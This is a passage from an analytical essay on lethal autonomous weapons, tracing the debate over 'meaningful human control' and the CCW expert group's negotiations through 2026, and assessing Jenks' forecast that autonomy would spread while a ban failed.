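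- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. Users can understand how the weapon works, and when it fails, it fails without doing serious harm.
- Accurate information. The commander knows what the attack is for, which objects the weapon will treat as targets, what its warhead does, and whether civilians are nearby.
- Timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene. Information goes stale, so people may need a way to stop a weapon that operates for a long time.
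- Accountability to a certain standard. This extends past the commander to those who make and maintain the weapon and those who supply the information.

Control in this sense comes in degrees. Moyes argued that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that searches a larger area for longer is less predictable and so less under control. He was especially concerned about the meaning of "an attack", the unit of action to which the legal judgments apply. A commander might reasonably treat a strike on several armoured vehicles in one valley as a single attack. But a commander who lets the weapon hunt similar vehicles across a whole province for a week is approving in advance many attacks that he knows little about. Moyes conceded that existing law doesn't settle where one attack ends and the next begins, and thought this was why states needed to agree on a standard.

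These elements partly answer Jenks' complaint that the Campaign could not classify existing weapons. Moyes accepted that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects. A ship's crew who switch on an anti-missile gun for a few minutes, in waters they can observe, might therefore have meaningful control over it without approving each burst. But Moyes gave no figures for the maximum area or duration of a search.

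The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from its 2012 directive that it kept in the 2023 update. It argues that no single threshold can suit every weapon and mission. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example of a defensive counter-drone system under heavy attack, which may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. Ney objected in principle, saying that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". On this view, control is useful only so far as it helps a force comply with the law.

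The flexibility is reasonable, but it makes violations hard to identify. In April 2016, Acheson complained that the United States had not made clear how much judgment an individual attack required. The Lieber Institute analysis cites Israel's Lavender system, which generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza, with operators reportedly spending about twenty seconds on each. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes, but it illustrates Moyes' second premise and challenges the view that human approval is sufficient by itself.

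### Agreement on the words

Jenks wrote little about the standard in his shorter pieces. In their Just Security report on the April 2016 meeting, he and Chris Ford called meaningful human control an "undefined term" and noted that states had not agreed on the amount or quality of control the law required. Britain offered another phrase, "intelligent partnership", and the meeting's recommendation referred to "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force". Jenks and Ford reported these differences without endorsing any phrase.

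The 2018 post by Jenks and Liivoja was more critical, and both quoted their own earlier words. Jenks had written of autonomy, in *False Rubicons*, that "the international community cannot even agree about what they disagree about". Liivoja had written that the "furious agreement" on keeping humans involved "hides a deep disagreement about what that means". The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Jensen quotes, identified one point on which states disagree. The officer who sets the rules of engagement, the commander who orders an attack and the soldier who carries it out each exercise a kind of control, and states had not agreed which kind they meant.

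Moyes had already replied to the charge of vagueness by arguing that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would also need further definition. He presented "meaningful" as a way to start that work, since states could accept the principle and then negotiate its content. This is a fair answer so long as states do negotiate the content, and by 2025 they had begun to. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of possible treaty elements dated 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it disables itself, and that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention. Much of this resembles Moyes' list, although "context-appropriate" partly accommodates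 the American view that no single threshold fits every case.

The drafters also changed the legal standing of the human-control requirement. A November 2024 draft would have prohibited using LAWS without such control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Article 36 (2025) considered the link between human control and compliance with existing law central to the text. In the December 2025 version, the chair moved the requirement from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to LAWS, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. This made it easier for a government to accept the measures while denying that the law already required them.

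Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for an explicit prohibition on weapons that inherently lack human control, and treated the exact term for that control as less important. The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, kept the original phrase, "meaningful human control", and its *Statement on Box V* (2026) ties accountability to it. In March 2026 the United States rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

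The July 2026 draft kept a requirement of human judgement and control, with practical measures that the ICRC urged states to preserve. It did not prohibit weapons that target people, the class that Jenks had wanted to halt. At the final session, Greece preferred the original wording but accepted "control and human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript. Israel objected to a reference to the moment of engagement. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that people have already made the critical judgment once they have chosen a specific target. Moyes would want them to be able to cancel the attack if the situation changed.

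The group adopted its report on 4 September (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026), but the November conference ended without a mandate to begin negotiations (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

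## Has Jenks' forecast that autonomy would spread and a ban would fail held up?

Jenks was right that autonomous weapons would spread and that governments would not ban them, at least up to late 2026. His reasons have held up less well. By September 2026, the parties to the CCW had agreed on a description of the weapons. But two months later they still could not open treaty negotiations, because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

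### The forecast

Jenks opened *The Gathering Swarm* with Winston Churchill's warning about the cost of waiting upon events. His own forecast runs as a chain:

- LAWS have existed for decades, mostly to defend against objects such as missiles.
- Advanced defensive systems become more prominent, including swarms, in which many drones cooperate.
- Other states build weapons to counter them, some of which are offensive LAWS.
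- In the near term, developers concentrate on places where few civilians are at risk.
- Armies eventually use the weapons widely in direct combat, which is "a matter of when, not if".
- Driverless cars and robotic surgery change how the public sees machines with power over life and death.

Jenks concluded that an outright ban was unlikely. He gave no dates, so a prediction that has not come true yet still could. He also left open whether the public would come to accept lethal autonomous weapons.

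Jenks expected robots to fight in swarms, but Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, had already predicted this in 2014, according to The Nation (2024). In October 2016, three US Navy jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California in a test described in The Cipher Brief's *Swarming the battlefield*. Jenks' more distinctive claim was that defensive autonomy would provoke offensive autonomy.

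### What armies use the weapons against

Current practice mostly fits the order Jenks expected. In the March 2026 version of its position paper, the ICRC found that armies typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time.

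In 2013, Jenks told an interviewer that offensive use of autonomous weapons would be "one of degrees", according to SMU. His example, the anti-submarine weapon, is at the low-risk end. Warships and military radars are slightly riskier targets, since merchant ships and air traffic radars also exist, but they are far easier to distinguish from civilians than a gunman in a town.

Some offensive LAWS are older than the forecast. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radar emissions, dates from the 1990s. Jenks allowed for exceptions by calling existing LAWS "largely" defensive, but Harpy shows that armies did not have to face an enemy's defensive swarm before building offensive ones.

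His starting point also leaves out landmines. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because a sensor sets off the explosion and nobody chooses the victim. On that view, one of the most common autonomous weapons of the last century was designed to hit people. Jenks could reply that a pressure plate doesn't select anyone, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy also excludes mines.

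The ICRC also reported that armies were loosening the constraints on where they use autonomous weapons and against what. Laurent Gisel, who heads its arms unit, said in August 2026 that armies were using the weapons in "broader environments", which increased the risk to civilians (Larson, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*). The ICRC wants new rules, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the trend it describes is the one Jenks forecast. The ICRC draws the opposite conclusion to Jenks and says states should legislate before the practice becomes hard to reverse.

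### Swarms and jamming

The evidence that swarms have been used in combat is weaker. Drones in a swarm share information and change tactics together, while a hundred drones flying preset routes are only a large salvo. The ICRC mentions the development of swarm technologies as a threat to existing legal limits, but this doesn't confirm that anyone has fought with a swarm. Makers' claims don't confirm it either, because they describe what a product can do. An investigator would need to know whether the drones coordinated during the attack and who picked the targets, which wreckage rarely shows.

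The best-known report of autonomous attacks also does not establish that a weapon chose and killed a person without an operator. In 2021, a UN panel investigating the war in Libya described weapons "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes this passage, which describes only how the weapons were programmed.

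The Libyan report suggests a different cause for offensive autonomy from the one Jenks gave. A drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams radio signals. Any army that faces heavy jamming, as both sides do in Ukraine, therefore has a reason to automate its attacks, even if its enemy has no swarm.

Much of the automation that helps drones withstand jamming does not make them LAWS. If a Ukrainian pilot marks a truck on his screen and the drone follows it after the picture cuts out, the pilot has selected the target. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target someone has already picked. If he instead tells the drone to search ten kilometres of road and hit any truck it recognises, the drone selects the target. The same model might do both, depending on its software, so a count of "AI drones" at the front would be little help in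 testing Jenks' forecast.

### Use in direct combat

Armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But much AI assistance does not involve a LAWS. US forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation. Such software helps people decide what to attack, and the ICRC treats it as a separate subject from LAWS.

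Experts told AFP in August 2026 that there was still no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, as Larson reported. Autonomous weapons are in use on the battlefield, but Jenks' prediction of wide use in direct combat has not yet come true for weapons that target people, the class his moratorium would cover. Some uses may have gone unconfirmed, for the same reasons that the Libyan case is hard to settle. Even so, the lack of a confirmed case helps advocates of a ban, because it suggests that a treaty could still come before such use becomes common.

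Jenks' point about driverless cars is the hardest to test. The survey reported on Duck of Minerva found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, but a single survey can't show whether opinion is changing. That would require asking the same question again of people who are used to riding in driverless cars. Governments, at least, have moved toward new rules.

### The talks from 2017 to 2026

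The GGE first met in 2017, and the CCW's parties adopted its eleven guiding principles in 2019. Neither the principles nor UN General Assembly resolutions are binding, but the Assembly can act by majority vote. The ICRC noted that 164 states supported an Austrian resolution in 2023 that stressed the urgent need to address the weapons. A second resolution followed in 2024.

The GGE met formally for another thirty days between 2024 and 2026. On 4 September 2026 it adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument, including a characterisation of LAWS. AFP's report *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) described this as a first step toward treaty talks. The GGE's December 2025 draft had referred to weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to the description Jenks had used for years. The United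 Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the adoption, records the American delegate saying that the group had long been unable to agree on a characterisation.

The group reached consensus partly by cutting provisions from the text. Over about fifteen hours at the end of the talks, American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed, according to InternetUA. These would have required autonomous systems to work predictably and reliably, users to take ethics into account, and people to review targets identified by AI before a strike. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up. Austria's delegate complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegate said the group had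 run out of time on some topics.

Support for a treaty had grown by then, though the available figures measure different things:

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 19, including 16 CCW parties | A ban |
| August 2026 | Over 70, including 66 CCW parties | Negotiations based on the GGE's text |
| October 2026 | 50 | A strict negotiating mandate, with 25 days of talks in 2027 |
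| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument |

The August figure comes from Stop Killer Robots (2026) and the October one from Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The November count comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A binding instrument could prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others, so the 98 states that support one cannot be compared directly with the 19 that supported an outright ban. The ICRC says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. Jenks' prediction about an outright ban has come true partly because much of the diplomatic effort now has a narrower aim.

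The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran through the following night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. Løvold clearly favors a treaty, as does his employer, Lex International, but his account is the most detailed.

Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed its main parts and suggested "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". The majority kept making concessions, and by 2 a.m. on Saturday it was offering to negotiate only "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", whose legal force states would settle later. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and ninety minutes later the text contained neither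 phrase.

The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that this work should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The Guardian noted that the instrument may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

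The United States would largely leave controls to individual countries, within the existing law of war. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, but by late September it had not published a new version, InternetUA reported. The 2023 directive calls for human judgment in checking autonomous systems, so the revision will show whether the United States keeps in its own policy some of what its diplomats opposed in Geneva.

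### What the veto explains

Jenks claimed that a ban was unlikely, and that it was unworkable because nobody could say which weapons it covered. The November conference supports only the first claim. Governments had already agreed on a characterisation of the weapons, and according to Løvold, the dispute on the last night was over whether to negotiate and whether to mention prohibitions. Russia's delegate had said in September that existing law was enough, that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that the weapons had large advantages, so Russia's stated objection was not about definitions either.

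This does not fully answer Jenks. Italy's delegate described the characterisation as broad enough to refine later, and states that agreed on the general wording might well have argued again over particular weapons, such as sentry guns, once negotiators had to decide what to prohibit.

The outcome depends heavily on the CCW's consensus rule, though. If the CCW decided by a two-thirds majority, 86 of its 128 parties could open negotiations. The 98 states the Campaign counted might have reached that number, depending on how many belong to the CCW. But Russia and the United States could still have refused to join any resulting treaty.

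Advocates of a ban reply that treaties can work without the major powers, citing those on landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW, and they signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. Norway began a similar process that led to the 2008 cluster munitions convention. The United States, Russia and China could not veto either treaty, and none of them has joined.

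The mine treaty is an especially good counterexample if mines are autonomous weapons, as the ICRC believes. Governments would then already have banned one kind of autonomous weapon that targets people, even though armies had used it for decades. But such a ban may not last when governments feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A government in that position would find it at least as hard to give up other autonomous weapons that Russia was free to build.

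The ICRC argues that some of the most effective bans came before armies had widely adopted the weapon, and cites the bans on exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. It is probably too late for an early ban on autonomous weapons in general. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), a paper critical of the weapons, concedes that the time to discuss full bans seems "increasingly in the past" because the major powers are committed to building such weapons. Weapons that target people are a better candidate for an early ban, as long as their use remains unconfirmed.

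Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would now have to pursue it outside the CCW, though some of them may not do so. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate, but its delegate warned in September against moving the discussions elsewhere. South Korea's delegate said that rules made without the major states risked being ineffective.
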